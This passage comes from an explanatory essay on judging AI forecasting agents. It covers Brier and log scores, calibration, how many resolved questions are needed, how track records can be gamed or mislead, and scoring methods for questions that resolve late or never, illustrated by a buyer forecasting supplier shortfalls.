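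All five models overestimated the probability of yes on average, with mean forecasts between 37% and 42%, at least 8 points above the share of questions that resolved yes. An error of that size adds at least 0.006 to the calibration term, which is nearly half of Gemini 3 Pro's total of 0.013. A buyer who finds such a bias in her own log can correct for it in later forecasts, provided the log is long enough to show that it isn't chance.

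Separating calibration from refinement can also change how we interpret an experiment. On a sample of 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues had an agent break each question into three to five smaller ones, forecast those, and pass the results to Gemini 3 Pro. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, which they take as evidence that more research effort improves forecasts. The calibration term fell from 0.026 to 0.008, meaning the probabilities moved closer to the observed frequencies. But refinement also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083, so the model got no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. A simple correction for the lean towards yes might have achieved some of the improvement with less effort.

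Calibration alone can favour a less informative forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do.

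Proper scores rank the informed forecaster above the uninformed one. The informed forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0085, and the uninformed one has 0.0099. The gap is wider on the log score, at −0.032 against −0.056, because these events are rare. Brier cautioned in 1950 that good calibration doesn't make forecasts useful, and that the most useful ones tend to be near 0% or 100%.

### What to compare the score with

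The buyer can't tell from a Brier score of 0.134 alone whether a forecaster is good. Even a forecaster that knows the exact probability of every event averages 0.25 on events with even odds and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat two forecasters' scores as directly comparable only when both answered the same questions. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the market price scored 0.149 on Polymarket's questions and 0.106 on Kalshi's, so an agent scoring 0.12 would have beaten Polymarket's price but not Kalshi's.

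Mixing easy and hard questions can also hide what an agent is good at. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 events at even odds and 50 rare events at 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the 5% rate for the rare events but improves its score on the even ones from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster's lower score looks better, though a firm that worries about rare disasters would much prefer the first. The buyer can score rare events separately to avoid being misled.

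The simplest comparison is with a base rate. Brier's paper includes ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Nobody would know that rate in advance, but a forecaster who used a historical rate of 20% would have scored nearly the same, 0.44.

For the supplier, the base rate was four bad quarters in twenty, or 20%, and it scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. The agent's 0.49 in January is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but better than the base rate that the buyer would otherwise have used. (Answering 50% looks good here only because the answer was yes. If 20% is the right rate, that habit scores 0.25 on average and the base rate 0.16.)

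Meteorologists often turn the comparison into a "skill score", which for Brier scores is

1 − (forecaster's score)/(reference score).

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the reference, and negative for worse ones. Brier's ten forecasts have a Brier score of 0.19 and the reference has 0.42, so their skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42 ≈ 0.55.

Dividing brings back the problem of incentives because skill scores, as Gneiting and Raftery note, are generally improper. The problem is worst if the buyer calculates a ratio for each question and then averages the ratios. With a base rate of 20%, she would divide by 0.64 after a yes but by 0.04 after a no, so errors on events that don't happen count 16 times as much. An agent that believes the probability is 30% would then get its best expected score by reporting about 3%. Dividing the agent's average score by the reference's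 average over the whole record is much safer, because the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. Subtracting the agent's average from the reference's is safer still, because the agent can't influence the reference and so does best to report what it believes.

If there is a market on the question, its price is usually harder to beat than a base rate. The buyer should use the price at the time of the forecast, since a later price reflects later news. An agent that can see the price can match it by copying it. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest that ambitious tests measure how much a system improves on the crowd, in which case testers can openly give the system the market's forecasts.

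No market will quote a price on the buyer's deliveries, but she could compare her agent with a second one. Metaculus's Peer score, which is designed for such comparisons, is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the same question. If a second agent had given 40% in February, the buyer's agent at 55% would have scored 100 × ln(0.55/0.40) = +32, and the second agent −32.

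These comparisons work only if the agents can't choose their questions. *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, warns that scoring people against the community's average encourages them to answer only where they think they know more than the community. A proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to report its true belief on the questions it answers, but doesn't determine which ones it should answer. *Mantic Monday*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes an extreme case in the points system that Metaculus used as its main score until late 2023. On many questions, forecasters were sure to gain points however wrong they were, so someone who wanted points could enter quick guesses on everything. The buyer should have each agent answer every question in her log and compare averages instead of totals.

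### Wrong answers in the log

All of these formulas assume that the log records what really happened. Suppose instead that the resolver flips a random fraction e of the answers. An event with a true probability p then appears in the log as a yes with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster earns the best expected score by reporting the probability that the question will be resolved as yes, allowing for errors in resolution. If 4% of answers are flipped, a forecaster that is 99% sure of yes should report about 95%, while a 30% forecast should rise only to 31.6%. Only about 2% of answers were flipped in the resolutions that Bosse and colleagues had checked. At that rate, a forecaster that is 99% sure should report 97%.

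Flipped answers do the most harm to confident forecasters, even when the confidence is justified. Suppose events have a 99% chance of happening, one agent reports 99%, and another reports 90%. If 4% of answers are flipped, their expected Brier scores are 0.048 and 0.049, so the more accurate agent still scores slightly better. But the less accurate agent has the better expected log score, at −0.213 compared with −0.236. This is another reason to prefer the Brier score when resolutions are unreliable.

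Paleka and colleagues calculated how much a forecaster could improve its log score by "clamping", which means keeping every forecast within fixed limits. They assume true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If 4% of answers are flipped, the best limits are about 7% and 93%, but they improve the average score only from −0.540 to −0.537. The buyer needs the real probability to make decisions, so she should spend her time rechecking the resolutions rather than ask her agent to shade its forecasts for such a small gain.

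Real errors also tend to go in one direction. An AI resolver that treats an empty search as proof of a no will record some true yes answers as no. If it misses one yes in five and makes no other mistakes, events with a 24% chance will be logged as yes 19% of the time. Training an agent on that log would teach it to report 19%, which is below the buyer's threshold, when the true chance is above it.

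### Annulled questions

The buyer should leave annulled and ambiguous questions unscored, as Metaculus does. This biases the record if one answer is more likely than the other to lead to an annulment, but not if the cause of the annulment is unrelated to the answer, such as a computer fault that destroys a ledger at random.

Suppose an agent correctly gives each of 100 events a 30% chance, and 30 happen. If nobody can prove that 35 of the other 70 didn't happen, and the resolver annuls those questions, 30 yes and 35 no answers remain. The agent's forecasts now seem far too low, because 46% of the scored events happened. Its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27, and an agent that wrongly gave every event a 46% chance would score better, at 0.25.

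The same thing could happen with deliveries. If a supplier does so badly in January that the buyer's firm cancels every order, the controller has to annul the question. An agent that gave this supplier an 80% chance of a shortfall would get no credit for the forecast, and the log would omit the worst quarter.

The buyer can measure how much annulled questions could change the average score by scoring the record twice, once with all of them counted as yes and once with all of them counted as no. Suppose 18 scored questions average 0.15 and the agent gave 80% to each of two annulled ones. The average over all 20 is 0.139 if both count as yes and 0.199 if both count as no. If the agent beats the base rate at one end of that range and loses to it at the other, the buyer has to check why the controller annulled those two questions before she can call the agent the better forecaster.

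## How many resolved forecasts are needed, and how a record can mislead

In January the buyer's agent beat the base rate on the supplier question, with a score of 0.49 against 0.64, but that is only one question. Before she relies on the agent for other decisions, she needs to know how many such wins it would take to show that the agent is better than the base rate, and what besides skill could produce them.

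### The sample size

Suppose every event in a record has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster says 70% each time and a rival says 60%. When an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The expected gain per question is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01,

and its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092. The noise on each question is therefore about nine times the difference she is looking for.

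Averaging over n independent questions reduces the noise to 0.092/√n, the standard error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The expected gap of 0.01 reaches that size at about 320 questions. But the observed gap will be smaller than expected half the time, so she would have only an even chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, the expected gap has to be 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 660 questions.

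More generally, if events have probability p, one forecaster reports p, and the other is off by d, the number of questions is

n = 4p(1 − p)(z/d)²,

where z is 1.96 or 2.80. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions.

| Rival's forecast when the truth is 70% | Expected Brier gap | Questions for 1.96 standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0025 | 1,290 | 2,640 |
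| 60% | 0.01 | 320 | 660 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 80 | 165 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 20 | 40 |

About 40 questions are enough to expose a rival with a large error, such as saying 30% when the true probability is 70%. Errors in confident forecasts can show up even faster. If an agent gives 2% to each of ten unrelated events and three of them happen, the buyer can stop trusting its 2% forecasts, because if they were right, the chance of a result at least that bad would be less than one in a thousand.

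The buyer's comparison is one of the hard ones. If the true probability is 30%, the agent forecasts 30%, and the base rate is 20%, the formula again gives 660 questions. At twenty questions a quarter, she would need more than eight years to collect them.

Nikos Bosse, then a researcher at Metaculus, reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. He drew true probabilities evenly between 0% and 100% and compared a forecaster who knew them with others whose forecasts contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of simulated tournaments with 50 questions. This is close to the 70%-and-60% example, where the worse forecaster wins about 22% of the time over 50 questions. Bosse used log scores and errors of varying size, so the agreement suggests that the problem doesn't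 depend much on the scoring rule or on whether the errors vary.

A reader of Bosse's notebook asked whether anyone should care about a difference too small to detect in 100 questions. Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten points matters. Whether it matters to the buyer depends on how many decisions she makes. If the thresholds for her decisions could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the worse forecast costs her, on average, half the Brier gap times the loss at stake. With a gap of 0.01 and a possible loss of $200,000, that is $1,000 per decision. She can ignore that for a single contract, but a firm that makes 200 such decisions a year would lose an average of $200,000 a year.

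Published tests are often too small to detect such differences. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* used 464 questions, which would give about a 65% chance of detecting the gap in the example. The 99 questions on which Metaculus compared bots with professionals in the spring of 2026 would give about a 19% chance. A result that isn't significant in a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good.

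### Questions that share a cause

These numbers assume the questions are independent. If a port strike delays twelve suppliers at once, the buyer has twelve resolved questions but has mostly learned how well the agent forecasts when there is a strike.

Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and the score gaps of any two questions in the same group have a correlation of r. If each gap has variance σ², the variance of a group's total is

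mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)r).

Independent questions would give only mσ². The n questions therefore contain as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, which statisticians call the effective sample size. With 660 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, it is 660/1.9, or about 350. The buyer would need about 1,250 questions to get back to 660.

Correlation reduces the effective number of questions much more when groups are large. If all 660 questions belonged to one group with the same small correlation of 0.1, they would count as about ten independent questions. Adding more would hardly help, because a single group with correlation r can never count as more than 1/r independent questions.

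The buyer won't know r, but she can avoid guessing it. Before any outcomes are known, she groups the questions by what they depend on, such as a shared port, raw material or customer. She then averages the score gaps within each group and treats each average as a single observation. This slightly understates the evidence when the questions in a group are only loosely connected, which is safer than overstating it.

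### Fast records and replaced models

An AI system can answer 660 questions in an afternoon because its provider can run many copies at once. At $8 a forecast, the price Scott Alexander paid for his question about colds, the 660 forecasts would cost about $5,300. Human superforecasters would cost $6.6 million at $10,000 a forecast, and few people would volunteer for the work. So a buyer who can't wait eight years for her own questions to resolve can have the agent forecast hundreds of public ones as well.

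She still has to wait for the outcomes. If she asks all 660 questions on the same day about the same three months, an oil shock or a new tariff could affect hundreds of the outcomes. She should spread the questions over several start dates, even though this makes the record slower to build.

If a record builds slowly, the provider may replace the model before the record is complete. In the supplier log, the January forecast came from a version dated 2 December and the February one from a version dated 20 January. To collect 660 forecasts from the first version, the buyer would have had to ask 13 or 14 questions a day for the 49 days between those dates. If each question took three months to resolve, she would have had no results until after the replacement.

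The old version's record is still a reasonable basis for some initial trust in the new one if the prompt, the search tools and the provider stay the same. If the provider still offers the old version, the buyer can find out how much trust by giving both versions the same open questions and comparing their forecasts, without waiting for outcomes. If the forecasts usually differ by two percentage points, most of the old evidence still applies. If they usually differ by twenty, she should start a new record and keep it separate, because an average over both records would describe neither version.

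### Easy questions and easy comparisons

Even a long record can make a forecaster look better than it is, for example if the forecaster skips hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster that wants a low average Brier score should sometimes decline to answer even when it knows the exact probability. If its average score so far is p(1 − p), with p below 50%, it should skip every event whose probability is between p and 1 − p.

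Gemini 3 Pro, the best forecaster in FutureSearch's test, averaged 0.134. That corresponds to a p of about 16%, so a forecaster protecting that average should skip everything between 16% and 84%. Such a forecaster would have skipped the supplier question, even though the buyer needed that answer more than a hundred forecasts of near-certainties. The agent's 55% forecast in February would have worsened the average whatever happened, because its best possible score was 0.45² = 0.2025.

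The remedy is to make the agent answer every question on a list that somebody else wrote. If an answer is missing, the buyer can fill in a reference forecast. Sempere and Lawsen suggest the crowd's median, but she could also use the base rate.

Someone judging a record whose questions the forecaster chose can compare its score with the one its own forecasts imply, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes. A forecast of q implies an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). Suppose an agent gives 2% to 100 events and five of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.048, which looks good next to 0.134 but is more than twice the 0.020 its forecasts implied. This check catches overconfidence on easy questions. It can't show skill, because a forecaster that always says 50% has an implied score of 0.25 and always scores 0.25, so it passes.

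Comparing an agent with other forecasters doesn't remove the problem if the comparison is too easy. Many contests subtract the average of the other entrants' scores from each entrant's own. Suppose two entrants give an event 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the copier's Brier score is 0.36 and the others average 0.40, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the copier scores 0.16 and the others average 0.20, so the copier gains 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that under this kind of Brier scoring, someone who copies the average forecast never scores worse than the others do on average. They also note that someone could enter bad forecasts under other names to make the competition look worse. The buyer avoids both tricks by comparing the agent with the score of the crowd's average forecast, or with one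 named rival, chosen in advance.

### Picking the best result afterwards

The buyer's agent gave 17%, 30% and 34% in its three January runs. A seller with such an agent could wait for each outcome and then report whichever run came closest. If the true probability is 30%, the median run has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and the seller's choice has 0.15. That improvement of 0.06 is six times the improvement from correcting a ten-point error. The forecast log's rules prevent this by fixing in advance which run counts and keeping the others.

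The same thing happens on a larger scale when a developer tests many systems. Suppose twenty agents are only as accurate as the base rate, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The chance is lower for agents built on similar models, because they make similar mistakes. A developer who announces only the best result also hides how many agents were tested.

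Even if the winner is good, its winning score probably overstates its skill. Suppose twenty agents are equally good, and luck shifts each one's average Brier score independently, with a standard error of 0.01. The agent with the best score will then look, on average, about 0.019 better than it really is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The cleanest fix is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. The alternative is a stricter significance test. With twenty agents, dividing the usual 5% significance level by twenty raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors. In the 70%-and-60% example, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference rises from 660 to about 1,250. A second round with 660 new questions usually requires fewer forecasts in total, because only the winner and its rival have to answer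 them.

Developers can also choose which contests to mention. Sempere and Lawsen warn that forecasters can enter several competitions and publicise the ones that went well. A buyer should therefore ask a seller for every contest its agents entered, under any name, and treat a refusal as a sign that the seller may be leaving out poor results.

### Why contests reward bold bets

Finishing first and forecasting accurately are different aims. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a contest in which every event has a 2/3 chance of happening if a hidden coin lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. An honest forecaster says 50% for every event. Two bold forecasters guess how the coin landed, so one always says 2/3 and the other always says 1/3.

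| Forecaster | Average log score if heads | Average log score if tails | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster scores best on average, but in a long contest it almost always comes second to one of the bold forecasters, and no one can tell from the results that the winner was guessing. In a real contest, an election might play the role of the coin, because it affects dozens of questions about trade, taxes and student loans. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

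Sempere and Lawsen show that bold forecasts can improve a player's chance of ranking near the top, even when questions are unrelated. They simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities and 30 other players, and gave one player perfect knowledge of the true distributions. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took the question closest to 50% and moved it at random to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than any other group. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five least often, even less often than unskilled forecasters.

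The incentive to distort forecasts weakens as contests get longer. In the tournament about quantities, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller once there were about ten questions. Adding questions helps less when their outcomes are correlated, since a hundred questions about one election amount to little more than a single bet.

It is unclear whether language models bet this way. Paleka and colleagues doubt it, because the models' answers aren't very consistent from one question to the next. But a record can mislead in the same way without any agent intending it. If a hundred developers enter agents with different leanings, the agent whose leaning happened to suit that season will score highest, and buyers will copy it.

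The remedies are to pay for average scores instead of rank and to compare results from several periods. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecasts, as well as the outcomes, must come from different dates. Otherwise one election, still undecided when the agents forecast, could determine the results in every period. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, which removes most of the reward for finishing just ahead of someone else.

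Contests that reward boldness may still be useful. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes research by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which competition led experts to emphasise what only they knew. Their forecasts became less alike, and combining them gave a more accurate result. A buyer could therefore benefit from such a contest by averaging many entries, even though it would mislead her if she hired the winner.

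### Calibration without knowledge

All the tricks described so far leave traces that a careful buyer could find. Mathematics also limits what even an honest, complete record can prove about a forecaster judged on its own.

Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

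The second forecaster needed to know only how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing even that, whatever the weather does. Their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), explains the proof as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the weather to make the forecaster look bad.

An adversary who controls the weather can defeat any forecaster whose rule is predictable by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. Suppose instead that the adversary had to announce its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest 10%, say, and be calibrated to within the rounding. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies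 that the forecaster can do as well without the announcement if it picks its own forecasts partly at random. A forecaster can therefore stay nearly calibrated against every possible sequence of weather using only past forecasts and outcomes, without any meteorology.

Many cleverer tests wouldn't catch such a forecaster either. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that if a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can pass it with the same high probability, on any sequence of outcomes. The reason is easiest to see in a test that lasts a single day, which can hardly fail anyone if it must not fail the forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

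Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that there are tests ignorant forecasters can't pass. However, to reject a forecaster, such a test has to use the forecaster's predictions about what would follow from data that nobody has yet observed, and a log of questions and probabilities doesn't contain these. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving very hard computational problems, such as factoring large numbers. So a way to pass a test without knowledge may exist in theory but be impossible to carry out.

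Despite these theorems, track records can still help compare two forecasters on the same questions. Calibration alone can't certify that a forecaster knows anything, and neither can most other pass-or-fail tests of a single forecaster. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved in *Comparative testing of experts* that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their reputations can identify which one in a fixed, finite time. In the alternating weather, a comparison would quickly favor the informed forecaster, who scores 0, over the ignorant one, who scores 0.25, even though both are calibrated.

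*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes another comparison, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each probability the other one gave. For example, if the agent is right, events to which it gives 20% and a rival gives 40% should happen about 20% of the time. This test is hard to fake but needs a lot of data. With ten bins for each forecaster there are 100 combinations, so a record of 660 questions would have fewer than seven in each on average.

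A better score shows only that one forecaster is better than the other. An agent that beats the base rate on the buyer's questions may still be far from the true probabilities. Beating the base rate is usually enough for the buyer, though, because she has to choose between the agent and the base rate.

These comparisons work only when both forecasters answer the same questions. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the Forecasting Research Institute as confirming that the superforecasters and the newer AI models on ForecastBench answered none of the same questions, so the claim of parity depends on the institute's statistical adjustment.

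### From public questions to private ones

Even if the agent has a long, honest record on public questions and has clearly beaten a good rival, the buyer still has to decide how well that record predicts its accuracy on questions about her suppliers.

The public questions may be very different from hers. Of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues examined in ForecastBench's question bank, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. Those questions followed two templates, which ask whether a country will have more of some kind of violent event than its recent average, or more than ten times as many. Another 509 asked whether a share price would rise. An agent could do well on these by predicting a few kinds of time series well. Polymarket's questions lean towards sports and cryptocurrencies, so a record there has a similar weakness. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence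 that success on current benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general, although they had no proof that it doesn't.

Public questions also come with news coverage and often a market price, while the most useful evidence about the buyer's deliveries is in her own ledger and her colleagues' emails. An agent that does well on public questions because it finds the right web pages may find little useful evidence about her deliveries. Public questions also tend to resolve soon, and an agent that forecasts well over weeks may not do so over years.

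Some skills should carry over from public questions to the buyer's, such as reading the criteria closely, starting from a base rate and getting the arithmetic right. A poor public record is therefore a better guide to how an agent will do on her questions than a good one. An agent that misreads Metaculus questions will probably misread hers too, but an agent that reads them perfectly may still have no information about her supplier.

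The best test is a backtest on her firm's own orders. She could take ten suppliers over the last twenty quarters and ask the agent, for each supplier and quarter, whether the supplier delivered less than 90% of its order, giving it only the documents and ledger entries from before that quarter. This backtest is cleaner than most because her firm never published the outcomes, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. She should turn off web search to prevent leaks, though the test will then measure only how well the agent uses her records and leave its research ability untested.

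Ten suppliers and twenty quarters make 200 questions. If the outcomes within each quarter have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 are worth about 105 independent questions. For events with a probability of around 20%, that gives her an 80% chance of detecting an agent that is consistently off by 22 percentage points. That is too few questions to show whether an agent is off by five points, but enough for her to reject one that makes large errors because it can't read her ledger.

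After that, she can combine the public and private evidence as she did for a single forecast. Suppose the public record and the backtest leave her at odds of 4 to 1 that the agent's probabilities are better than the base rate's. Over her next twenty live questions, the agent's total log score is 1.0 lower than the base rate's. If the questions are independent, she multiplies her odds by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which lowers them to about 1.5 to 1. She might keep using the agent at those odds, but she should get a second opinion before signing another $40,000 contract on its advice.

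## Forecasts whose outcome comes late, depends on a decision or is never observed

The supplier question resolved in a little over three months and could be settled from a single ledger. Some of the buyer's other questions will be harder to score. If she asks whether the supplier will still exist in ten years, she can write clear criteria but has to wait until 2036 for a score. If she asks whether sending an inspector would improve its deliveries, she may never get a score, because nobody can observe the same supplier in the same quarter both with and without the inspector.

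### Long-range questions

Suppose the firm wants to design a machine around a part that only this supplier makes, so the buyer asks whether the supplier will still be in business at the end of 2036. She can get some evidence sooner by adding a nearer indicator, an event that resolves early and bears on the distant one. The supplier has a large loan to refinance by the end of 2028, say. The agent gives refinancing an 80% chance. It puts survival to 2036 at 85% if the supplier refinances and at 35% if it doesn't. Its long-range forecast should then be

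0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 75%.

In January 2029 she can score the 80%, but not yet the 85% and the 35% that link the indicator to the distant event. By 2036 she will have an outcome for only one of those two. An agent could therefore forecast every indicator accurately and still be wrong about the links. If the real chance of survival after refinancing is 60% rather than 85%, for example, the long-range forecast should have been 55%.

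Some indicators are hardly worth asking about. Learning the indicator's outcome should improve the long-range forecast's Brier score by the average squared change in that forecast, which here is 0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.04. If the two links had been 76% and 71%, the long-range forecast would still be 75%, but the improvement would be only 0.0004.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a way to find useful indicators for a complicated subject, here the risks from AI. The institute asked experts to draw simplified networks of events, with probabilities for how each event bears on the others. This is a sensible way to choose questions, but the experts' opinion of which events are informative is itself partly a long-range forecast.

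Studies of human forecasters don't yet give much reason to trust one group over another on long-range questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, but those results cover only the first three years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Researchers have scored some human forecasts that ran for twenty-five years, with encouraging results, but language models haven't existed long enough for such a test.

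The buyer can still check whether the agent's later forecasts match its earlier conditional ones. If the supplier refinances and the agent then puts survival at 70% instead of 85%, she should ask what else has changed. A new competitor, for example, might explain the drop. If there is no good explanation, the 85% was probably never a considered estimate, or the provider has replaced the model.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

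Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams, asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other team, and pays more to those who come closer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can resolve in time, or at all.

It isn't obvious why this should produce honest forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three agree. Any of the three answers would win if everybody gave it. But if one person always does the serious modelling, the other two know this, and all three expect serious modelling to lead to the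 same number, then the other two can win only by doing it too.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. They promised one group prizes for the most accurate forecasts, and a second group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the error in each person's middle estimate, the first two groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40) and both did better than the third. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first (p = 0.03).

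This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but much weaker evidence that it works for forecasts about the next century, because the questions resolved within four weeks and the panel was predicting things that superforecasters are known to predict well. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios but say the gains in information may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

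Reciprocal scoring fails when the teams share an error. Two AI companies gave 7% and 8.8% for the question about colds, and these forecasts would earn excellent reciprocal scores even if the right figure were 30%. Two teams of copies of one language model would agree even more closely because they are the same model, whether or not their forecasts were accurate.

The method also penalises knowledge that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find whatever one person finds. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a team can't find the buyer's private ledger by searching. An agent that has read the ledger and puts the probability at 55%, but expects the other team to report 30%, would get the best reciprocal score by reporting 30%.

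### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to deal with this by letting later forecasters see the earlier forecasts. People report one at a time, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The last person's forecast then stands in for the outcome. The final few people receive a flat fee, and everyone before them is paid for moving the forecast towards the last one. If somebody moves it from q₀ to q and the last forecast is r, the payment is

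r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% earns 0.082 if the last forecast is 40%, and loses 0.026 if it is 20%.

The last person has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of their own, so the last forecast should be the best informed. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if enough people come between each paid forecaster and the last one, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to misreport. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and each know at least a little, and that their evidence is independent once the outcome is given.

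Independence is the assumption that AI forecasters are most likely to violate. Suppose an event starts at 10%, and five agents in turn read the same article, which justifies doubling the odds once. If each agent treats the earlier reports as new evidence, they double the odds five times and the market ends at 78% instead of the correct 18%. An agent that noticed the mistake and tried to move the forecast back to 18% would lose money unless the later agents noticed it too.

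Ordinary markets that pay out at their own final price have even less to keep them accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market later proved right on 75% of the replications, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their pay, so its accuracy is not evidence that self-resolving markets work.

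In both methods the buyer can audit the forecasters, but she can't check their answers against an outcome. She can check that the teams were separate, which models and sources they used, and how they have scored on questions with observed outcomes. She can also mix some short-range questions into the list without marking them. If the panel agrees closely on those and is wrong, she should expect the same on the rest.

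### "If A, then B" is not the effect of A on B

A conditional question is about how likely B is if A happens. If A doesn't happen, the resolver annuls the question. The buyer might ask how likely a shortfall is if her firm sends an inspector to a supplier, and how likely it is if the firm doesn't. She wants to know the difference between the two answers, but only one of the questions will resolve each quarter, so she never gets a score for that difference.

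The difference can also have the wrong sign even when both answers are right. Suppose the firm has records from 200 quarters across many suppliers, and mostly sends inspectors to suppliers that are already struggling.

| Supplier | Shortfalls with an inspector | Shortfalls without |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Healthy | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 41 of 100 (41%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

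An agent that answers 41% with an inspector and 22% without is perfectly calibrated on both conditional questions. A buyer who reads the gap as the effect of inspections would stop them. But inspections reduce shortfalls among struggling suppliers and among healthy ones. Half the quarters involve each kind, so if the firm always sent an inspector the rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%, and if it never did the rate would be 40%. (This assumes that nothing else affects both the inspections and the deliveries.)

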